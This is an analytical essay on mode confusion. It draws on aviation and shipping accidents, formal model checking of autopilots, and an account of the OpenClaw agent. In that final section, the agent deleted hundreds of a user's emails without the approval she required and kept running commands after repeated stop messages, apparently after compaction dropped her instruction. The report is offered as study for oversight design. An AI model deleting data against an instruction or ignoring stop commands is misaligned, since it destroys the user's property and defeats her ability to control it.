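The mode panels on that 747 showed when inertial navigation was armed or engaged, but had no light for heading mode. If the pilots had left the switch in heading, they would have had to notice that a light was missing. People are bad at noticing missing signals, as the simulator test with the vanished glideslope pointer showed. If the pilots had turned the switch to inertial navigation too late, they would have had to notice that the panel showed the mode as armed instead of engaged. The investigators thought that these inadequate displays may have contributed to the error, and noted that most newer aircraft show heading modes.

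Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a current autopilot display that shows armed modes in white and active modes in green. A pilot who looks at it can hardly mistake one for the other. But a white label would not have told the crew of flight 007 that the armed mode would never engage on their heading. *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, by the NASA researcher Barshi (2024), calls for systems to show when the conditions for an expected mode change are not met. A message that the aircraft was moving away from the track it was supposed to capture would have warned the crew if they had turned the switch too late, but not if they had never turned it.

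The error was visible in several places besides the mode panel. At each waypoint, the aircraft's coordinates differed from the planned ones, and the inertial systems could display a steadily growing distance from the track. Depending on how the pilots had set their navigation displays, a needle would have shown full deflection from Bethel onward. The aircraft also made none of the required turns. The 12-mile miss at Bethel after 49 minutes should have been enough to alert the crew, because the inertial systems were accurate to within 2 miles for each hour of flight. Korean Air Lines' procedures called for a careful pass directly over Bethel to check for such errors. Controllers in Anchorage had the flight on radar until 13:27 but were not required to tell the crew their position when radar service ended.

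Other indications were reassuring. The inertial systems were working properly, although they were not steering the aircraft. They signalled that the aircraft had reached a waypoint when it drew level with that point, however far off to the side it was. They also calculated the time remaining along the planned route rather than from the aircraft's true position, so the times ran down to zero as expected. The crew based their position reports on these readings, so the reports to controllers sounded normal.

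Even the distance reading showed little sign of the error for most of each leg. It measured the straight line to the real waypoint, and at the start of a 300-mile leg, being 50 miles off track adds only about 4 miles to that line, while being 100 miles off adds about 16. The mismatch became obvious only near the waypoint, where the distance should have fallen towards zero but didn't because the aircraft was off track.

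About five hours into the flight, the crew had an independent check. Another Korean Air Lines flight, 015, was supposedly four minutes behind them on the same route and 2,000 feet higher. The two crews compared winds by radio. Flight 007 had 15 knots from the south-west, while flight 015 had 35 knots from the north-east. When the crew of flight 015 asked about the difference, someone on flight 007 answered, after a pause, "maybe it can be so." The crew of flight 007 did not follow up the discrepancy, which the investigators took as a sign that they had lost some awareness of their situation. The investigators could say only that there was potential for fatigue from repeated changes of time zone.

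The investigators found that it was not uncommon for crews to forget to return to inertial navigation after using heading mode. In most of the cases they reviewed, the aircraft strayed less than 60 miles, but one in May 1983 got 250 miles off track and passed two waypoints before anyone noticed. In September that year, another 747 flew for about two hours after a change of route before its flight engineer questioned the position. These crews also missed their mode displays and other cues for hours, but over less dangerous territory. *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993), an article in The New Yorker, reports that Flight 007 was near a Soviet military base and 360 miles off course when the fighter attacked, and that 269 people died.

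### A freeze that never took effect

Applying this to AI agents is conjecture, since neither the investigators nor Barshi dealt with them. But flight 007 suggests how a user might behave after announcing a code freeze in a product that has no such mode.

Such a user will probably take ordinary signs of progress as evidence that the freeze is in force. The agent may mention the freeze in its plans and summaries even though no software enforces it, much as the inertial systems kept marking waypoints on a route the autopilot was not flying. If the user then notices something odd, such as a configuration file last modified today, the accident suggests they will look for a harmless explanation before doubting the freeze. An experiment could test both predictions, for example by comparing how quickly people notice a forbidden edit when the agent's progress reports do and don't mention the freeze.

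Any careful check after the first hour would have shown the pilots that they were off course, but an agent's past work reveals little about whether a freeze is enforced if the agent has respected it so far. A user could instead test for a lock by asking the agent to change a file that doesn't matter. If the change goes through, there is no lock. A refusal is much weaker evidence that a lock exists, because the model may have simply chosen to refuse.

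### A loose cable on the bridge roof

The Royal Majesty left St. George's in Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 passengers and crew. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. He set the autopilot to its navigation mode, in which it steered along a programmed track and used satellite (GPS) positions to correct for wind and current. Half an hour out, his belief about how the ship was navigating was still correct. He compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

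The GPS receiver lost its signal at 12:52 because the cable had come loose from the antenna. It regained the signal briefly at 13:09, then lost it permanently at 13:11. These times come from a logger at the back of the bridge that recorded course and speed from the GPS. For the rest of the voyage, the logger recorded a speed of 12.7 knots and a course that alternated between 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was heading 336 degrees.

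The cruise line had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning when it had no satellite signal. Dead reckoning estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, heading and speed. It works well over a short gap, but over a long one wind and current push the ship away from the calculated position, and the calculation doesn't account for this drift.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. It displayed DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no valid satellite position) in much smaller characters than the rest of the status information. It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, so an officer in the console seat probably couldn't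 hear the chirp.

The autopilot did not check whether positions were marked invalid. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using its data would check whether they were valid. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for such a receiver to indicate that it was dead reckoning, so each company chose its own approach. The NTSB still held that STN Atlas should have programmed its autopilot to read the marking, since it claimed compatibility with the standard.

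As a result, the autopilot stayed in navigation mode and the console looked exactly as before. An officer could have identified the mode correctly without realizing that the autopilot was no longer correcting for wind and current.

An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off course, both by pressing on its tall sides and by raising a current that the NTSB estimated could by itself carry the ship about 8 miles in a day. At 22:25 on 10 June, the Royal Majesty grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The investigators said the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, which fits a count from departure. Counted from the first loss of signal, it was about 33 and a half hours. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

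### Cross-checks that shared a fault

To catch bad GPS positions, the ship's autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if its result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This worked as long as the GPS was using satellites. Once the receiver also began dead reckoning, from the same gyrocompass and speed sensor, both calculations left out the effects of wind and current. Both positions were then wrong by about the same amount in the same direction, so the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

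The human checks had the same weakness. The master (the ship's captain) required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they used coordinates from the GPS. When he came to the bridge, he looked at the chart and at the electronic map on the radar screen, and both showed the ship on its track. The chart and the map agreed because their positions came from the same GPS receiver. The NTSB concluded that the plotting did not verify the GPS data.

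Loran-C was independent of the GPS and, as far as investigators could tell, worked throughout. After the grounding it showed the ship's actual position. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of only about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's track, because by 19:20 the error was around 15 miles. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, said he considered Loran-C a backup in case the GPS failed, but he could use it that way only if he knew the GPS had failed.

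The depth sounder was independent as well, but someone had left its alarm at 0 metres, the setting for harbours. Set to the usual 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Looking for buoys should have revealed the error, but the officers interpreted what they saw in light of the GPS position. At about 18:45 the chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A target appeared on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. When the master asked about the entrance buoy, the chief officer told him they had passed it.

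The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master twice that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. His lookouts reported a yellow light and high red lights to port, which were not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The master had made a reasonable effort to check on the voyage, but he was relying on an officer whose confidence came from the faulty receiver.

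### What the officers believed about the GPS

Investigators found the separated cable and reproduced the fallback in tests, which supports the account of the equipment. The warning letters also worked and should have been on the screen for the whole voyage. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen them, though they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on other occasions. The officers were plotting GPS coordinates every hour, so the NTSB inferred from the plots and the testimony that they had read the numbers off the screen without noticing the letters. There is no direct record of where anyone looked.

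Its explanation of why they missed the letters is more speculative. The GPS had often lost its signal for a few minutes, which the crew called "chopping". When this happened, the letters appeared, the autopilot's alarm usually went off, and the map jumped around on the radar screen. Perhaps the officers had learned to disregard the letters and wait for the alarm. The investigators called this "primary/backup inversion", Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's term for when people come to rely on a backup warning and stop monitoring the primary indicator. On this voyage the map didn't jump and no alarm sounded, so the crew "probably believed" that they had no reason to doubt the GPS. They also "may have believed" that they didn't need a second source of position after three and a half reliable years.

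The cautious wording is appropriate. The officers testified that they trusted the GPS, but people explaining a grounding have reasons to say they trusted their equipment, and one of these officers had already misled the master about a buoy. The chain of events can be right even if the officers' account of their beliefs is partly wrong.

A few months earlier, the cruise line had moved the antenna to stop the chopping. The crew complained much less afterwards, but the cable lay unprotected across the bridge roof, where someone could trip over it. The investigators couldn't determine what had pulled it loose. The move probably made the GPS more reliable from day to day, and also gave the officers fewer reminders that the signal could fail.

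### An instruction that has dropped out

An agent may follow a user's instruction until the instruction leaves its context window, for instance through compaction. The user was right at first to think the agent was following it, and may even have checked, as the navigator did with Loran-C. The Royal Majesty case suggests that this early check will make the user less inclined to check again.

Users will probably discover the lapse from its consequences, and how soon they do will depend on the agent's work. The Royal Majesty was off course for more than a day in the open ocean, but the error did no harm until the ship neared the shoals. An agent that has lost the rule "don't delete anything" may similarly spend hours on tasks that involve no deleting. The ship drifted steadily, so a good position check would have revealed the error well before the grounding, whereas an agent may show no gradual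 change before it breaks the rule in a single step.

Judging by the accident, users will also choose checks that rely on the same faulty source. They may read the agent's summary of its work, or have a second agent review that summary. If the first agent has lost the instruction, its summary may not mention a violation, and the second agent has no other source. Asking "are you still following the rule about deletions?" puts the rule back into the context window. The agent will probably answer yes, and that may be true from then on, but the user learns little about what the agent did in the previous hour. A version-control history, which records every saved change to the files, is closer to Loran-C because it comes from software outside the model, but it helps only if the user looks at it before anything has gone wrong.

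To prevent similar groundings, the NTSB recommended that ships compare positions from several independent receivers and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. An agent could similarly pause when an instruction is about to leave its context window and ask the user whether it still applies. But many of these instructions would no longer matter, and a user who dismisses the questions by habit could miss an important one, as the ship's officers may have overlooked the letters on their GPS.

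## An altitude capture that disarmed, and how to model the operator's belief

Operators can end a mode without realising it. In a NASA flight simulator, an airline captain set the autopilot of an MD-88 to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. As the aircraft began to level off, he adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet.

Everett Palmer of NASA published the case in 1995, in a paper named after the captain's reaction, "Oops, it didn't arm." It was one of five altitude deviations in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Palmer and others later used it to test a method for finding such problems automatically, by comparing a description of the autopilot with a description of a pilot's beliefs about it.

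### A tenth of a second

The MD-88's pitch mode determines whether and how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode (VERT SPD) it climbs at a rate the pilot selects, in airspeed mode (IAS) it climbs at whatever rate keeps the selected airspeed, and in altitude hold (ALT HLD) it stays level. The pilot can also arm an altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. Without one, an aircraft in either climbing mode keeps climbing.

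When the capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP. This mode levels the aircraft off smoothly, and then the autopilot switches to altitude hold. The autopilot disarms the capture when it enters ALT CAP.

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes the sequence below. It begins after a missed approach, with the crew cleared to climb to 5,000 feet.

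| Altitude or time | What happened | Pitch mode | Armed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 ft, level | Captain sets 5,000 ft and a climb of about 2,000 ft a minute | VERT SPD | ALT |
| Passing 4,000 ft | Captain presses the airspeed button | IAS | ALT |
| 3 seconds later | Autopilot starts to level off | ALT CAP | blank |
| 0.1 seconds after that | Captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 ft a minute | VERT SPD | blank |
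| 5,000 ft | Captain notices that the aircraft is still climbing | VERT SPD | blank |
| About 5,500 ft | Aircraft levels off after the captain presses altitude hold | ALT HLD | blank |

Before ALT CAP engaged, turning the wheel would only have changed how the aircraft got to 5,000 feet. Afterwards, the same turn replaced the only mode that would have stopped the climb, and no armed capture remained to take over. This is a mode error by Norman's definition, but the captain had almost no chance of avoiding it, because a tenth of a second is too short to read a display and stop a moving hand. According to a summary titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, he had looked at the mode display before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changed while he was reaching.

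His diagnosis was also wrong. The capture did arm, and it stayed armed through about 2,000 feet of climb. He probably didn't know that a capture could disarm before the aircraft reached the target altitude, so he assumed it had never armed. A pilot who draws that conclusion will take more care next time to check that the capture has armed, which would not have helped here.

After the wheel turned, the display's only sign that nothing was armed was a blank where ALT had been. The vanishing glideslope pointer in the 737 simulator was the same kind of cue. At 4,000 feet a minute, the crew had about 15 seconds to notice the blank.

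### The autopilot and the belief as two machines

Palmer's case came to light because a captain happened to turn a wheel at the wrong moment while researchers were watching. To find such moments without relying on luck, Rushby and colleagues described the autopilot as a state machine, which consists of the states a system can be in, the events that can happen to it, and the transitions that determine which state each event leads to. In vi, the two modes are states, and pressing a key that switches between them is an event.

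Each component of a complex system has its own modes, so Degani, Kirlik and Shafto describe the system's status as a vector of all its active modes. On the MD-88, the two entries that matter for the level-off are the pitch mode and whether a capture is armed. It also matters whether the aircraft is near its target altitude or has reached it, but the exact altitude does not.

Four states are enough to predict whether the aircraft will level off: holding its altitude, climbing without a limit, climbing with a capture armed, and levelling off in ALT CAP. A pilot's mental model might plausibly have no ALT CAP state and include only the other three: holding, climbing without a limit, and climbing with one. In that model, a capture stays active until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it.

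Leaving ALT CAP out of the mental model is not necessarily an error, because the pilot may know about it and regard it as part of how a capture works. People need mental models that are simpler than the machine, and a simplification is acceptable as long as it never leads to a wrong prediction.

Let δ(s, e) be the state the machine enters when event e occurs in state s, and let β(b, e) be the operator's belief after the same event, starting from belief b. Let α(s) be the correct belief for machine state s. In this example, α assigns the same belief, "climbing, will level off", to both the armed state and ALT CAP. Initially b = α(s), and each event moves the pair (s, b) to (δ(s, e), β(b, e)). A potential surprise is any reachable pair in which b differs from α(s).

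The MD-88 case then takes four events, plus the arrival at which the pilot discovers the mistake.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Holding altitude | Holding altitude | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Climbing, no limit | Climbing, no limit | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing, capture armed | Climbing, will level off | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | Climbing, will level off | Yes |
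| Pilot selects vertical speed | Climbing, no limit | Climbing, will level off | No |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | Climbing, no limit | Holding altitude | No |

In the fourth row, the autopilot changes mode without a command, but the pilot's belief remains correct until the pilot's next action. A warning about uncommanded mode changes would therefore flag every normal level-off, while the comparison flags only the sequence that misleads the pilot.

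To find such sequences, a computer starts from the first pair, tries every possible event, and records each new pair it reaches. It repeats this from each new pair until it finds no more. With four machine states and three beliefs, there are at most 12 pairs, so the search must end. The search covers every path through these pairs, not just the one a crew follows in a simulator.

### What the search found, and what it found after the repair

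Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, carried out this search, a technique called model checking, with Stanford University's Murphi program. He wrote the autopilot's logic as six short rules and required that the pilot believe a capture is active exactly when one is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP. In 0.24 seconds, on a desktop computer of the time, Murphi found a sequence that broke the requirement: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

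That is the MD-88 event. It is modest evidence for the method, because Rushby knew the answer before he wrote the rules. The search's next result is more impressive.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had examined the same logic by hand in 1997, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators. To fix the fault Palmer had observed, they proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude. With this change, the captain would still have changed the climb by turning the wheel, but the capture would have ended it at 5,000 feet.

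When Rushby added the repair to his rules, Murphi found a new surprise: pressing altitude hold now disarms the capture. Suppose a pilot climbing to 5,000 feet levels off at 3,000 to avoid traffic, then resumes the climb. The pilot still expects to stop at 5,000, but the capture is no longer armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported this problem. Rushby checked that the problem was in their original specification and had not been introduced by his translation.

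Rushby then changed the rules so that altitude hold would suspend the capture instead of disarming it. Murphi found a third surprise. A pilot could cancel the capture early in the climb by pressing the capture button again, but during ALT CAP, pressing it would not stop the aircraft from levelling off. Rushby wrote that the best solution was not obvious. For simplicity, he made the button do nothing during ALT CAP, and Murphi reported no errors in any of the seven reachable states.

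That last result depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows the button does nothing during ALT CAP. In Rushby's rules, pressing it then changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief. A real pilot who doesn't know this will press the button and believe that the capture is off. The search found no problems partly because Rushby had changed the rules for the pilot's belief as well as those for the autopilot.

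Leveson and Palmer had also warned that if the capture stays armed close to 5,000 feet, the autopilot may return to ALT CAP as soon as the captain selects vertical speed, and the two modes may alternate rapidly. The aircraft would no longer overshoot, but the captain might wonder why the wheel had no effect. The search could not have detected this problem because Rushby's requirement covered only whether a capture was active, not which pitch mode the pilot expected.

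### A pilot who forgets

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot. He added an event called "whoops", which could happen at any time and reversed the pilot's belief about the capture. Murphi found many errors, as expected. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it and correct his belief before every action. He required the belief to be right only after the pilot's own actions, when it matters for predicting their effects. With the final design, Murphi again found no errors.

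The pilot in Rushby's model looks at the light and acts on it in a single step. But in the simulator, the captain looked at the display, reached for the wheel, and touched it after the mode had changed. Rushby's rules don't represent time, so a gap of a tenth of a second is equivalent to a gap of ten minutes. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the search with a simulation that does represent time.

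This pilot's diligence is also doubtful. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) may well describe the same mode-change experiment as Rosenkrans, though it reports that 10 of the 12 pilots, not 11, missed the problem until the aircraft was significantly off its path. These pilots had two displays for monitoring the approach. Rushby's light proves that the information a pilot needs is available, which is useful to know about a design, but a separate experiment is needed to show that pilots use it.

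### A condition the display did not show

How much a pilot needs to know depends on the task. Degani and Heymann illustrated this in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* with an imaginary machine that always reaches the same final state when the user triggers it, but by one of two routes, depending on some condition. A user who cares only about the final state can ignore the condition. But if one route does something dangerous, such as deploying an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight, the user has to know that the condition exists and whether it currently holds.

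The first piece of knowledge has to come from the user's mental model, and the second from the display. The model and the display are adequate for a task if together they let the user reliably predict what the machine will do next, in every respect that matters for the task. Neither can make up for a gap in the other. A light that shows the condition doesn't help a user who has never heard of it, and knowing about the condition doesn't help if nothing shows its current value.

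Degani and Heymann found both gaps in the autopilot of a modern airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and the autopilot starts its capture at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend to 8,000. The pilot enters 8,000, and the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the controller had asked for 6,000 feet, the pilot would have made the same kind of entry, and the aircraft would have continued to climb indefinitely.

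Which of these happens depends on the altitude at which the capture began, here 7,000 feet. The aircraft captures the new altitude if it is above that, but the autopilot drops the capture if it is below. Pilots did not know this because neither the manual nor the training mentioned it.

Experience could even teach pilots the wrong rule. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) showed that the same autopilot uses a different comparison during an ordinary climb in vertical speed mode, where entering any altitude below the aircraft's current one removes the limit on the climb. A pilot who had learned this would expect that entering 8,000 feet at 8,500 feet during a capture would also remove the limit, but it doesn't.

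A crew described the dangerous outcome to NASA's confidential reporting system. They were climbing through 26,500 feet toward 27,000 when a controller cleared them down to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude during the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. They were then at 28,500 feet, which at that rate would have taken nearly seven minutes to reach.

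Teaching pilots the rule would not have helped, because they could not have applied it. The capture begins at a different altitude each time, depending on the aircraft's rate of climb and other factors, and the display does not show this altitude in advance or keep it afterwards. A pilot would have to notice the automatic mode change as it happened, read the moving altitude scale, and remember the number. Degani and Heymann concluded that only a change to the display or the autopilot would solve the problem. The display could show the capture's starting altitude or whether a capture will take place. The second would be easier to use because the pilot would not have to compare altitudes.

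This conclusion is more convincing than most claims that training will not help, because it doesn't depend on pilots being careless or forgetful. If two situations look identical to a pilot and the same entry has opposite effects in them, even a pilot who knows the rule perfectly can't tell which situation they are in.

### A cruise control on an exit ramp

One rainy night, Asaf Degani was driving on a highway in traffic moving at about 40 miles an hour. He set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for another ten miles or so. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control.

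The exit ramp ran downhill at first, then uphill to a curve and a busy intersection. Degani took his foot off the accelerator and let the car slow down. As it dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over to maintain the speed he had set. He lost control of the car, and it sped into the intersection, which was fortunately empty.

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) analysed this incident with a modelling framework that Degani set out more fully with Michael Shafto and Alex Kirlik. Their analysis distinguished five states of the cruise control: off; on with no speed set; on with a speed stored but inactive, which happens when the driver brakes; engaged but overridden by the driver with the accelerator, as on those ten miles; and controlling the car's speed.

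When the driver releases the accelerator, the car simply slows down if the cruise control is on with no speed set, but it slows only to the set speed if the cruise control is engaged and overridden. The controls looked the same in both states, and that car had no indicator to tell them apart, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told by looking at it which would happen.

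This gives a precise test for a display. In the notation used for the MD-88, let d(s) be what the user sees in state s. The display is inadequate if two states s₁ and s₂ look the same, so that d(s₁) = d(s₂), but some event e has different results in each and the task depends on that difference. For the cruise control, e is releasing the accelerator.

The test assumes that the user remembers nothing. Andre and Degani adopted this standard because they thought designers should not make people remember a machine's state. The standard is strict, and many everyday devices that cause no trouble would fail it. Most drivers probably remember setting the cruise control a minute ago, but they can forget after ten miles, and the designer cannot know how long it will be before the driver releases the pedal.

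### Where the machine and the pilot in the model come from

Degani and colleagues state that their analysis requires someone who knows how the machine behaves and can describe it formally. The tasks and the user's mental model must have formal descriptions too. The machine must also be deterministic, meaning that in any given internal state it responds to a given input in only one way, which can't be assumed of a language model. To learn how the machine behaved, the researchers needed extensive simulator time and help from an aircraft manufacturer.

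Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched a real MD-88 autopilot, since he only wanted to demonstrate the technique. His models had between seven and 14 reachable states, far fewer than the possible combinations of a real airliner's 25 or so modes. Rushby pointed out that engineers who check computer hardware in this way routinely search tens of millions of states, so size alone need not be an obstacle. Getting the rules right is probably harder than searching the states they produce. NASA's Langley Research Center was also studying whether formal techniques could uncover mode confusion, and *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) used a flight guidance system as its example.

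A simplified model of the machine can also produce false alarms. For example, Rushby's rules let an aircraft reach an altitude before coming near it. He allowed such impossible sequences on purpose, because if the looser model never produces a surprise, a stricter one won't either. But when the search finds a sequence that leads to a surprise, someone still has to check that an aircraft could fly it.

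The mental model is harder to justify because nobody can directly observe what a pilot believes. Rushby's defence was that he was testing designs. If a design contradicts a belief that the training material encourages, or that any reasonable person would form, it is a poor design whether or not a particular pilot holds that belief. Finding such a contradiction is convincing evidence of a flaw, but finding none shows only that the design is consistent with the beliefs that were tested.

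Real pilots' beliefs vary. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation did something unexpected. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Some pilots who explained an event badly might still have predicted it or flown it well. But for the hardest event, a model that assumed a fully informed pilot would have described only about one pilot in five.

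Research of this kind can supply beliefs for the search to test. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) found that some pilots wrongly assume that vertical navigation always takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. An analyst could write that assumption as a state machine and have the computer list the situations in which it is wrong. Rushby suggested doing the same with an instruction manual, or with the habits of a pilot moving from one type of Airbus to another. He also proposed measuring a design's complexity by the size of the smallest mental model that is never wrong. If a pilot needs a model with a great many states to predict what the autopilot will do, the autopilot is probably too complicated.

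The search cannot estimate how often a surprise will occur or how serious it would be. It treats a sequence that pilots go through every day the same as one that might come up once in a decade, and it does not distinguish a surprise that would cause a crash from one that would only prompt a puzzled remark.

If an airline's flight recordings include autopilot modes, researchers could use them to count how often pilots select vertical speed while an MD-88 is in ALT CAP. Some of those pilots would have known what they were doing, so the count would give an upper limit on how often pilots were surprised as the captain was.

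## The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and told it to wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails without her approval and did not stop when she told it to from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when software replaces earlier conversation with a summary. If she was right, her agent changed without any action on her part, whereas the MD-88 captain had ended his level-off through his own action.

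### A rule that had worked for weeks

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. It had worked for weeks on what she called a "toy" inbox before she tried it on her real one. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

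A software developer's weblog (Willison, 2026) reproduced two of Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat. The agent's messages contained the commands it was running, with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, much as surprised pilots ask what the automation is doing now. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said she couldn't get it to stop until she killed all the processes on the host computer.

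Her post about the deletion is dated Monday, 23 February 2026. Gizmodo wrote that she had posted over the weekend. Time zones could explain the difference, since a post made on Sunday evening in the United States has Monday's date in Europe. The deletion probably happened on the day she posted or shortly before.

Sources differ on how many messages she lost. TechBriefly reported more than 200, Windows Central reported hundreds in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, IBTimes UK reported thousands, and Gizmodo reported the entire inbox. None cited a count from the mailbox. "Hundreds" is the safest figure because it agrees with the only specific number. One of the agent's comments used the word "trash", so some messages may have been recoverable, but neither Windows Central nor Tom's Hardware reported whether she got them back.

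### "Stop" and "STOP OPENCLAW"

Yue may have had a working stop command all along. After she posted, another X user told her that saying just "stop" would have aborted the agent's current task, and that she should repeat the word if several tasks were queued. Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware also said that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. PC Gamer found variations on the command in her screenshots, but never the word on its own. Neither outlet reported testing whether "stop" works.

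If those readers were right, the software around the model checked for a message consisting of only that one word. "Stop" would then have worked as a control, while "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model as an ordinary message. Similarly, a vi user who types the word "escape" in insert mode adds six letters to the document and stays in insert mode. People naturally add emphasis or explanation when they try to stop a colleague, but here the extra words may have kept the software from recognizing the command.

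It is also unclear whether the model read her sentences in time. A model reads new text only when the software starts another round, and the comment about looping suggests that a single command may have been deleting emails in batches, which can remove a lot of mail before the next round begins. Killing the processes worked because it did not require the model to read anything.

### How a summary can lose a rule

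An agent that reads an inbox fills its context window quickly, because every email it opens takes up space. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw's software has a model summarize the older part of the conversation. The software saves the summary in the session's transcript and keeps the most recent messages word for word. In the next round, the agent's model receives the summary followed by those messages. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk, and only what the model receives changes.

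Yue had given her instruction before the agent worked through the inbox, so it was probably in the older part of the context window by the time the window filled. The recent messages would mostly have been lists of emails and command results. The instruction then remained in the context only if the summary included it.

The agent's access to her mail did not depend on the summary, because the software supplies the list of tools separately in each round. An agent that could delete messages before compaction can still delete them afterwards, even if the summary omits an instruction not to.

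A summary is also more likely to lose a prohibition than a task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the work. An inbox agent needs to know which emails it has already sorted, or it will have to start again. It can continue without knowing that it must ask first, but it will then do the wrong thing.

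### The user's two states and the agent's

Yue's mental model of the agent may have had two states, "suggest only" and "free to act". In that model, her instruction put the agent in the first state, and only her approval could move it to the second, no matter how much email it read. She has not described her thinking this way, but the model fits her instruction and her surprise.

The agent also has two relevant states, but they are different ones. The text of the rule is either in the context window or not. Typing the rule puts it there, compaction may remove it, and typing it again puts it back. In either state, the software will run a deletion command if the model produces one.

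| Event | Rule's text | Can the agent delete? | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the agent to wait | Present | Yes | Suggest only |
| Agent reads the inbox | Present | Yes | Suggest only |
| Compaction drops the rule | Absent | Yes | Suggest only |
| Model produces a deletion command | Absent | Yes, and it does | Suggest only |
| User sees the commands in the chat | Absent | Yes | The agent is disobeying |
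| User kills the processes | No agent running | No | The agent has stopped |

The user's belief and the agent's state diverge in the third row. Compaction changes the agent's state, but the user's mental model does not include compaction, so her belief does not change. She discovers the difference two rows later, from the agent's behaviour.

Strictly, the belief was false from the first row, because the agent could have deleted messages at any time and the rule only made that unlikely. To represent this, each of the agent's states needs a probability that the agent deletes something without approval, p₁ while the rule is in its context and p₀ when the rule is missing. In a real suggest-only mode, the probability would be zero. If Yue's explanation is right, compaction moved her agent from p₁ to a higher p₀.

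This also explains why weeks of testing misled her. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, as her account implies, every successful session gave her evidence about p₁ but not p₀. She wrote afterwards that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had worked for weeks. This is one person's account of her own miscalibration, but it is more direct than anything the 737-300 study could offer. She may have known about compaction beforehand. If so, that would be inert knowledge, like some pilots' knowledge of the autothrottle rule, which they understood but did not apply.

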